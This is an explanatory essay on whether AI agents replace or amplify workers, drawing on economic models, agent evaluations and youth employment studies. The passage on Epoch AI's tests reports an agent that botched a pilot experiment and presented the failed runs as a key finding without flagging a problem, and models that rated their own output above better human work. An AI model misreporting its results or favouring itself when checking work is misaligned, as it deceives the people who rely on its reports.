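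Interviewees in *The impact of artificial intelligence on enterprise software user roles* (2026) described similar changes, including designers who turn their designs into code. But back-end developers, who work on the parts of software that users don't see, were still predicting that AI would let them do a wider range of tasks. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) cites earlier research in which designers made prototypes in code and engineers generated text and layouts.

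Merging jobs can threaten the people whose tasks others take over. Some designers interviewed for *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) found AI useful in their own work but worried about content designers, who write the text in software, as companies pushed AI adoption. One designer said AI was letting designers and product managers do developers' tasks, and expected it to replace junior engineers within a year.

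These interviews don't show how many employers have formally merged roles or employ fewer people as a result. Anthropic's data on Claude Code show that people outside software use a coding agent, but not whether their job descriptions have changed. In *TBM 432*, the newsletter writer cutlefish points out that being able to produce more kinds of things doesn't mean having the expertise behind them. A product manager's demo may replace only the written description of a feature, and an engineer may still have to build the version that customers use.

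## Do AI agents that work on their own change the answer?

AI agents that can finish whole pieces of work are a bigger threat to the marketer who reviews contracts than to the lawyer. If an agent can review all ten contracts and send the two unusual ones to the lawyer, the company doesn't need the marketer to operate it. The lawyer is safer as long as the agent still gets stuck on some contracts and flags them. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they do less well at office work that is harder to test.

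### Two forecasts with deadlines

The case that AI agents replace workers starts with how capable agents have become. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and put it in a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". OpenAI says the model can update customer records, do online research and test software by itself. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. But he added that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

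Dario Amodei made his forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs on May 28, 2025, so its five-year limit ends in May 2030. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he also said that unemployment could rise to between 10 and 20 percent. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this.

Mustafa Suleyman set a much closer deadline. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers "will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That period ends between February and August 2027. Fortune (2026) took him to mean that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck", but his forecast was about tasks, not jobs. Amodei said only that AI *could* eliminate the jobs, so it will be hard to prove him wrong even in 2030.

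Amodei softened his tone in May 2026, but in a policy essay that June he still thought large and lasting job losses were very likely. He suggested that they may be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) lists his proposals, which include wage insurance and tax breaks for companies that keep their staff. He would add a basic income if demand for human labor fell permanently.

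Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he had seen no significant impact from AI on the US labor market so far, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. McCrory was describing the present, so he and Amodei could both be right. In September the company set out three scenarios for US jobs, which Jassem (2026) covered in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, with a four-year horizon in the headline.

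### Who gains when AI can work alone

Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a model to compare AI that can only give advice with AI that can also do the work. In the model, people differ in knowledge and problems differ in difficulty. Someone who can't solve a problem can ask a more knowledgeable person, but this takes up that person's time. Firms therefore have less knowledgeable people ("workers") try each problem first, and keep more knowledgeable people ("solvers") for the problems the workers can't solve.

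If a worker can solve a share $z$ of problems, and each question takes a share $h$ of a solver's day, then one solver can support

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers who each attempt one problem a day.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A solved problem is worth $100, and answering a question takes a quarter of a day. A trainee can solve 40 percent of problems, a mid-level adviser 80 percent and a top expert 95 percent. The expert can then support 6.7 trainees, who solve 95 percent of their problems with that help. If each trainee earns $55 a day, the expert keeps 6.7 × ($95 − $55), or about $267.

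Now add AI, and assume as Ide and Talamàs do that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time:

1. **AI works alone and knows as much as a trainee.** An agent earns $40 a day by itself, so that is what a day of computing costs. Employers won't pay a trainee more than they would pay for an equally good agent, so the trainee's pay falls to $40. The expert supervises agents instead of trainees and earns more.
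2. **AI works alone and knows as much as the mid-level adviser.** A day of computing now costs $80. The trainee asks AI for help, pays about $12 a day for it and keeps $68. The mid-level adviser has to compete with AI and loses the advisory role. The expert can supervise 20 agents, because each gets stuck only one day in five.
3. **AI knows as much as the mid-level adviser but can only advise.** It can't earn anything by working alone, so its advice is nearly free. The trainee keeps almost all of the $80. The expert has no agents to supervise and has to compete with the free advice.

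| Daily earnings | Before AI | AI solves 40%, works alone | AI solves 80%, works alone | AI solves 80%, only advises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee | $55 | $40 | $68 | about $80 |
| Mid-level adviser | $167 | $267 | $80 | about $80 |
| Top expert | $267 | $367 | $300 | about $100 |

In the full model, people's knowledge varies continuously, so people also switch roles. In the first case, the best solvers leave to supervise AI, and the remaining human workers have to get help from less knowledgeable solvers. Firms become smaller and less productive. In the second case, the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work, and firms become larger and more productive.

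Ide and Talamàs find that AI restricted to advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that can work alone gives the largest benefit to the most knowledgeable. But total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a government that restricted AI to advice would trade some output for more equality.

They use this to explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. In experiments, AI often helps the weakest people most, whereas companies tend to see AI as complementing skilled staff and replacing less skilled staff. Most of the experiments tested assistants that gave advice, but the companies may have been thinking of AI that does the work. If so, the experiments with chatbots at IG and Procter & Gamble may be a poor guide to what happens to non-specialists once agents are common.

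The model ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, so it can't represent a marketer who knows more about marketing than a lawyer but less about law. It also assumes that anyone who fails to solve a problem knows they have failed and asks for help. Suppose instead that the agents in the second case hand in wrong answers that look right, and the expert has to spend a quarter of a day checking each answer. The expert can then supervise only four agents instead of 20 and makes $60 a day from them, less than the $95 from working alone. So the agents aren't worth using, even though they are right 80 percent of the time.

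### Agents on Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI tests agents on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. It grades the agents by the standard it applies to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks in October 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

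In November, Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

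If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. But the remaining 18 points may take much longer, because the requirements that models still miss are probably the harder ones. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that need judgment. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

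Some of the failures were of a kind that Ide and Talamàs assume does not happen. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A human researcher would have to know the experiment well to catch this mistake, and the agent gave no sign that it needed help. In November, models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for companies that hope to use AI to check work.

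No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing the test even as it takes over more tasks.

Partial credit has the opposite effect and makes agents look closer to replacing people than they are. Every task in October's round would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it. The Remote Labor Index instead gives agents real freelance projects and measures whether the finished work is good enough. In 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of 240 projects to that standard, according to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues. Those agents are now more than a year out of date, so the figure better illustrates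 how much the scoring matters than what agents can do today.

Epoch AI is also a small research organization, and its tasks are quite different from most of the legal, accounting and marketing work Suleyman had in mind. Its results make his deadline look ambitious, but they don't show whether AI will meet it.

### One engineer and half a million lines of code

Agents have done much larger software projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the rewrite took 11 days.

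GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer directed most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

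For a rough estimate of the savings, suppose the team would have been five engineers who each cost $250,000 a year. The project would have cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million. One engineer for three and a half months costs about $73,000, which brings the total with AI to about $193,000. That is roughly a sixth to a thirteenth as much, leaving out the time of the colleagues who helped.

The other four engineers have lost work only if GitHub would have done the rewrite without AI. In that case, several years of their work has disappeared, and GitHub has to find them something else to do or employ fewer people. But most rewrites probably wouldn't have happened without AI, because companies don't like to assign a team for a year or two to replacing a program that already works. If this one wouldn't have, one engineer has done a project that the company couldn't previously justify, which is what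 the amplification claim predicts.

The team's ordinary work is more worrying. If one engineer can direct agents just as productively on new features, GitHub will need as many engineers as before only if it wants several times as much software.

A rewrite is also unusually well suited to agents. The old program already does what the new one is supposed to do, so nobody has to work out what customers want, and engineers can run both versions and compare the results. Few office tasks can be checked so thoroughly against an existing answer. Both companies had reasons to choose a project that would go well and publicize it, since GitHub sells coding agents and Anthropic owns Bun.

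### Narayanan's argument that people will stay in control

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to remain mainly a tool for collaboration for now. He explained why in a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference, published as Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*.

His first reason is that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their capability. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time across ten kinds of task might always succeed at seven kinds and always fail at three, in which case a company can automate the seven. Or it might fail three times in ten at every kind, in which case someone has to check everything. The agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined don't distinguish between these two cases.

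The team therefore measured four aspects of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent succeeds every time at the tasks it can do.
- **Robustness:** whether it still works when its surroundings change a little.
- **Calibration:** whether it can tell if it has succeeded.
- **Safety:** whether people can recover from its mistakes, which they may not be able to do if it deletes a company's live database.

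Accuracy rose dramatically across models that three leading companies released over about two years, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and working without supervision.

His second reason is that writing code is only the middle layer of a software engineer's job. Engineers first decide what to build, and after the code is written they test it, maintain it, fit it into customers' systems and understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, and he thinks the other two layers are growing. If AI did that third instantly and the rest stayed the same, an engineer would get 1.5 times as much done, far less than ten times. Narayanan compares the engineer's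 future job to operating a crane, where the machine does the lifting and a person stays in control.

Evidence from actual use mostly supports his view about deciding. In Claude Code sessions, people make most of the planning decisions while Claude makes most of the execution decisions. Epoch AI also found the same weakness in open-ended work in models released after his talk.

The evidence on reliability is less clear, because his measurements don't include the models from the autumn. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task. But this is the kind of average Narayanan objects to, since it doesn't show whether Astra fails at the same quarter of the tasks every time or fails unpredictably at any of them. Mollick writes that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities are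 no longer a matter of simple errors, which suggests some progress, though one user's impressions are weak evidence.

The Bun rewrite is harder to reconcile with the view that the work of delivering software isn't shrinking. If the new version is about as long as the old one, reading it at one line per second would take about 149 hours, or nearly 19 eight-hour days. The whole project took 11 days, so the supervising engineer almost certainly didn't read all the code and must have relied heavily on other ways of checking that it worked. If the new version holds up, one engineer has taken responsibility for half a million lines without understanding them in the way Narayanan describes. If it doesn't, some of the work of delivering it has only moved to whoever fixes the bugs later.

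This suggests that the work of delivering can shrink too when tests are good enough to replace understanding. Narayanan would probably agree with part of this, since he argues that AI is best at tasks whose results people can verify, and that human effort will move toward evaluating AI systems. But building good tests for a program may take only a few people, and his argument doesn't show that companies will need as many evaluators as they once needed builders.

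### Designing AI for collaboration

Some researchers argue that what developers try to build matters as well as what agents can do. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it, until robots are ready to take over. The second helps a trained mechanic by suggesting tests, handling the paperwork and creating practice cases. Both could make maintenance cheaper, but only the second makes the mechanic's expertise more valuable.

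Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies might choose automation even when the other kind of tool would produce more. One is that skilled workers who are hard to replace can demand a share of the profits. Suppose a product earns $100 million, of which these workers get $30 million more than they could earn elsewhere. If automation reduces the total to $90 million but leaves the workers with only $10 million of it, the owners gain $10 million although the company produces less. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame developers' business models and the AI field's focus on building machines that outdo people at everything. They acknowledge that their assessment of where investment is going is informal.

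In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) turn the idea into a research program for "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can step in partway. They argue that if coding agents had learned to produce finished programs directly, without code that people could read, engineers could only accept or reject the result, and the agents would replace engineers instead of making them more capable. Unger and Narayanan think AI in many other fields is in roughly that position, because developers have few records of how lawyers or doctors get from a question to an answer.

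They also want agents that respond faster. They point out that if a colleague leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question, you are at best delegating to that colleague. GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, so by that standard using it is clearly delegating.

White-box agents would help most with the failures that Epoch AI found. A researcher who could see that 22 percent of the runs had returned nothing might have stopped GPT-6 Astra before it drew the wrong conclusion. But the records needed to build such agents are just as useful for automation. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting them for that purpose, in some cases from their own employees. Readable code hasn't prevented substitution in software either, since it also lets one engineer direct many agents.

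The goal is also disputed. Gans finds the term "pro-worker AI" unclear. This matters because, in Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that can only advise helps some workers (trainees) but hurts others (experts).

### Whether competition allows it

The usual reply to proposals for steering AI is that companies will use whatever costs least. Some people in the AI debate worry that businesses built around AI from the start will force their competitors into faster layoffs, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). *Who's Driving your AI Transformation?* describes economic research on a stronger version of this worry, in which companies automate even though it leaves all of them worse off. A company that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but the drop in those workers' spending hurts every company.

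Suppose ten companies each pay their workers $1 million a year, and AI could do the same work for $700,000. A company that automates saves $300,000, but its former workers spend $1 million less at the ten companies. If half of those lost sales would have been profit, the companies lose $500,000 in total, or $50,000 each. So a company that automates is $250,000 better off than if it hadn't, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves $300,000 and loses $500,000, which leaves it $200,000 worse off than if none had.

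This example explains why a company that worries about the effects of automation might automate anyway. It isn't a good forecast of a slump, because it makes the extreme assumptions that the workers find no other jobs and that the AI suppliers spend none of their revenue on the ten companies' products.

Competition doesn't always favor automation, though, because the cost of mistakes can outweigh the savings. Narayanan reports that many companies that rushed to automate are now discovering the limits, the costs and even the legal liabilities. As with the lawyer's review of AI drafts, a person is worth paying for as long as the errors they prevent would cost more than their pay.

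Falling AI prices won't directly change that comparison, but they make the person a larger share of the cost. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. In the earlier example of a $20 AI draft and a $100 legal review, halving the price of AI saves only $10, so a company that wants to cut costs further will look for savings in the review.

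Tax policy also affects whether a person or software is cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than investing in software. If a person does a task for $80 plus $20 in tax, and software does it for $90 with no tax, a company will choose the software even though the person costs less before tax. Equal tax rates would remove that bias without anyone having to decide which technologies are good for workers.

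More active steering is harder. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, calls it very difficult and risky. It notes that officials who review grant applications don't currently consider how a technology will affect demand for labor. To do so, they would have to predict the effect years ahead, for technologies that may not exist yet.

Governments have more influence where they are the customer. Public insurance programs pay for 43 percent of US health spending, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest these programs could set their payment rates to support nurse practitioners who use AI tools. A hospital would then have a financial reason to choose a tool that helps a nurse practitioner make a diagnosis over one that makes the diagnosis on its own.

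## Has AI reduced employment in whole occupations?

There is no good evidence so far that AI has caused widespread job losses. The clearest warning sign is that employers in the US and France are hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI, because interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time.

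### Hiring, headcount and disappearance

Suppose 1,000 people under 30 work in an occupation. Each year 300 of them leave and employers hire 300 others. If employers cut hiring to 200 and 300 people still leave, headcount falls to 900 after a year, although nobody has been laid off. If departures also fall to 200, headcount stays at 1,000, so employment figures don't show that newcomers have a third fewer openings.

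A fall in hiring is weaker evidence of replacement than a fall in headcount. The strong form of the substitution claim, that AI eliminates whole occupations, would hold only if headcount kept falling for years until employers needed almost nobody, as happened to telephone operators.

Headcount can also rise more slowly than it would have without AI. So studies need a comparison group of similar workers whom AI affects less, and much of the disagreement is about whether the groups are similar enough.

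### The 19 percent gap for young workers

The most prominent study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a US company that runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths.

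| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if their number had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. The study's headline figure of 19 percent is the difference between 110 and 89, as a share of 110. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by 11 percent, and the rest of the gap, nearly half, comes from growth in the other jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

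Experienced workers show no comparable gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed jobs, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. A shortfall of that size could seriously hurt people starting a career and still be hard to see in national employment figures.

The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If firms were dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI, that rate should have risen.

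### Whether it matters how people use AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to compare occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks with those where they use it to augment their work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in automation. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40.

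Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment. It was associated with about 2 points more employment growth for workers aged 41 to 49, and a slightly smaller gain for older workers. So the gap depends on the kind of use, but the evidence that automation hurts young workers is stronger than the evidence that augmentation helps them.

The categories are also imperfect, because a conversation that counts as augmentation can still lead to someone other than the user losing work. Occupations with a lot of automation may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

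The age pattern may exist because AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge from experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but this relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees.

Differences between states are another hint that AI has reduced employment. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where they use it least. But states with heavy AI use may also have more of the companies that hired too many people during the pandemic.

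### How far the payroll result can be trusted

The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations, or account for remote work. Adjusting for education changes the gap much more. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but 9 points less after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees.

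Which number is better depends on why education affects the estimate. If the job market for graduates got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is closer to AI's effect. If AI can do what graduates learned at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference.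 Young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside the ADP sample, which includes few very small firms.

In a shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study and argued that it is a mistake to read the decline as an early effect of AI.

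*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of 65 million US workers. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm advertises jobs for people who will integrate generative AI into its work. Starting in 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms. This tests AI's effect on employment more directly than comparing occupations does, though early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways.

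### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the decline, exposed jobs should have got worse after it became available. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) test this with monthly records of US unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. They roughly estimate the probability of being unemployed and claiming benefits by dividing the number of claimants in each occupation group and state by the number of people who work there.

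This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones such as construction. The gap widened during the pandemic, when many office workers could work from home, and then narrowed sharply from early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. In the most exposed occupations, the risk was rising before the launch and leveled off afterward.

A simple before-and-after comparison can wrongly attribute a rise in risk to ChatGPT's launch. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in February 2022, rises by 0.05 percentage points a month until October and then stays at 1.4 percent. The average is higher after the launch than before it, even though the risk didn't change when ChatGPT launched.

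Frank and colleagues found something similar in the real data. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022. When the model leaves out interest rates, unemployment risk in exposed jobs seems to rise a lot after the launch of ChatGPT. The launch adds almost nothing to that risk once the model allows interest rates to affect exposed and unexposed jobs differently.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for interest rates, and their gap hardly changed. But they used estimates of how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates before 2020. These mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how higher rates affected technology companies in 2022. The approach used by Frank and colleagues has a weakness too. Interest rates and AI use both rose over much of the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.

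The two studies also measure different things. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so claims data largely miss the people employers have stopped hiring. To cover them, Frank and colleagues examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to get jobs highly exposed to AI, a decline that began months before ChatGPT came out. They were also less likely to get well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem for graduates.

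This is strong evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but weaker evidence about what has kept it going. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had lost the gains they made relative to others during the pandemic, and they then fell about 17 points below their position in 2018 and 2019. The end of a temporary boom doesn't explain that second drop. The claims data also end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn data in December 2024, so they can't show much about the effect of the latest agents.

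It seems unlikely that employers cut hiring in early 2022 because they expected better AI. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work could be automated but didn't change their hiring plans.

### France, Canada and the Nordic countries

In France, hiring has fallen much more than headcount. A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC compares hiring on permanent contracts in November 2022 and March 2026. For people aged 21 to 29, hires fell 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The gap narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

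But young people also left permanent jobs less often. Endings of permanent contracts fell 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. If an exposed occupation had 100 hires and 100 departures before, it would now have about 72 hires and 77 departures, a net loss of only 5 people despite 28 fewer hires. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues add in *Generative AI*, their own account of the study, that total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

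The roughly 7,000 French firms that answered a central bank survey in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais. However, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, partly because firms' use of AI is still modest.

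The evidence from Canada is less worrying. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. Hiring fell regardless of exposure, and almost 90 percent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. A second Statistics Canada study in November reached a similar conclusion, according to the MoneySense headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

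The Bank of Canada did find that, since 2019, unemployed people from highly exposed occupations have become less likely to find a job relative to those from less exposed ones. The rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal in the two groups. This resembles the American and French pattern, but a change measured from 2019 could have begun well before ChatGPT's release.

In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard link surveys about AI use to official records of what people earn. According to Frank and colleagues, the second round of this data shows that almost everyone uses chatbots in workplaces that support them, but shows no measurable effect on earnings. People who use AI earn more than those who don't, but they already did before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against large effects on people who have jobs. It is weaker evidence about people looking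 for a first job, because someone who was never hired has no earnings that could be affected.

Sweden looks more like the US. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people are faring worse in exposed occupations such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers is rising. It attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

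### Software developers

AI can now write, test and debug most ordinary code, and developers increasingly direct it and check its work. The first version of the ADP study found that by July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly a fifth from its peak in late 2022. Their base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though the difference had narrowed by mid-2026. The faster growth may only mean that firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

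Developers are also the occupation where a fall in employment has the most possible explanations other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and job postings for developers peaked in early 2022. Rising interest rates then made it harder for young companies to raise money. A change in US tax law the same year required companies to spread the cost of developers' salaries over five years instead of deducting it immediately. A company with $1 million of revenue and $1 million of developers' salaries could therefore owe tax despite making no profit.

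Later events make some of these explanations less convincing. Congress restored the immediate tax deduction for US research spending in July 2025, yet the gap for young workers in exposed jobs kept growing over the following year. That gap covers many occupations, so it doesn't isolate the effect on developers, and hiring may take time to recover. Frank and colleagues also found that in a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk in computer and mathematical jobs rose after ChatGPT's launch, and they accept that AI may have contributed there.

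Overall, AI probably explains some of the recent weakness in hiring of junior developers, but the slump began without it.

### Translators

Machine translation can produce usable drafts of most routine texts, which leaves translators to correct the drafts or work on legal, literary and other difficult material. Translators and interpreters are among the most exposed occupations in the French study.

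The best estimate of job effects is for an older technology, machine translation. In a 2025 study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of the University of Oxford compared local US labor markets and found that translator employment had grown more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without machine translation, there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The occupation still grew, so the effect would not show up in a headcount alone.

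Translators' pay seems to have fallen too. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 percent of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and lower budgets at publishers could explain some of the losses.

Employment data are particularly poor at showing what happens to translators. Many are freelancers, so they don't appear in payroll records or counts of permanent contracts. A translator whose clients send half as much work still counts as a translator in most statistics. US figures also combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech, so growth in interpreting can hide a decline in written translation.

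### Radiologists

Radiologists have been cited as an example of an occupation about to disappear since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. AI can flag suspicious areas in scans, put urgent cases first and measure tumors. Radiologists still make most final diagnoses, discuss them with other doctors and talk to patients.

Demand for radiologists has risen. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, 4 percent more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015. The number of training places reflects how many people can enter the occupation, and entry is where young developers are having trouble.

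Radiologists' pay would probably have risen without AI, because an aging population needs more scans and the supply of radiologists grows slowly. Training takes years and the number of places is limited. The figures therefore don't show that AI made radiologists more valuable, as in the O-ring model. Licensing, liability and insurers' rules also keep radiologists in the process even where software might read a scan well enough alone.

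Radiology is good evidence that a machine can do an occupation's best-known task very well for years without reducing employment. It is weaker evidence about occupations that don't require a license and where demand isn't growing, such as much of customer support.

### Customer-support workers

In customer support, AI agents answer routine questions, look up orders and process simple refunds, and pass harder cases to people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list customer support among the occupations where employment of young workers has fallen substantially. Employment of older workers in the same occupation stayed fairly stable or grew, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute. Across occupations, base pay has changed little with AI exposure, so employers seem to have adjusted how many young people they hire more than how much they pay them.

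Companies were moving support work abroad and to self-service websites long before ChatGPT, and either change could reduce the number of entry-level jobs in the US. Neither obviously explains why young workers have fared so much worse than older ones. When the work is shrinking, firms may hire few new agents and let the number fall as people leave. Young workers would then lose out most, whether the cause was AI or offshoring.

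Some companies have also cut support staff and then changed their minds. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because of an AI system for answering calls. It reversed the decision the next month, after the workers' union said call volumes were rising.

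These cases show that companies can misjudge what AI can do and announce replacements they don't achieve. But Klarna kept its assistant and didn't say it would rehire 700 people. Reversals are also more likely to make the news than cuts that go to plan, so a few well-known examples can't show how common reversals are. The systems were much weaker than today's, so a company that tried again in late 2026 might get a different result.

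### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so AI accounts for about 0.3 percent of the total if the companies' explanations are right.

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI may have other causes. A company that hired too many people or is losing money may say instead that it is becoming more efficient with AI, because that sounds better to investors. Frank and colleagues call this "AI washing". Some companies may also cut staff to pay for AI investments, or because they expect AI to do the work later. AI is then part of the reason for the layoffs, but it hasn't taken over anyone's tasks yet.

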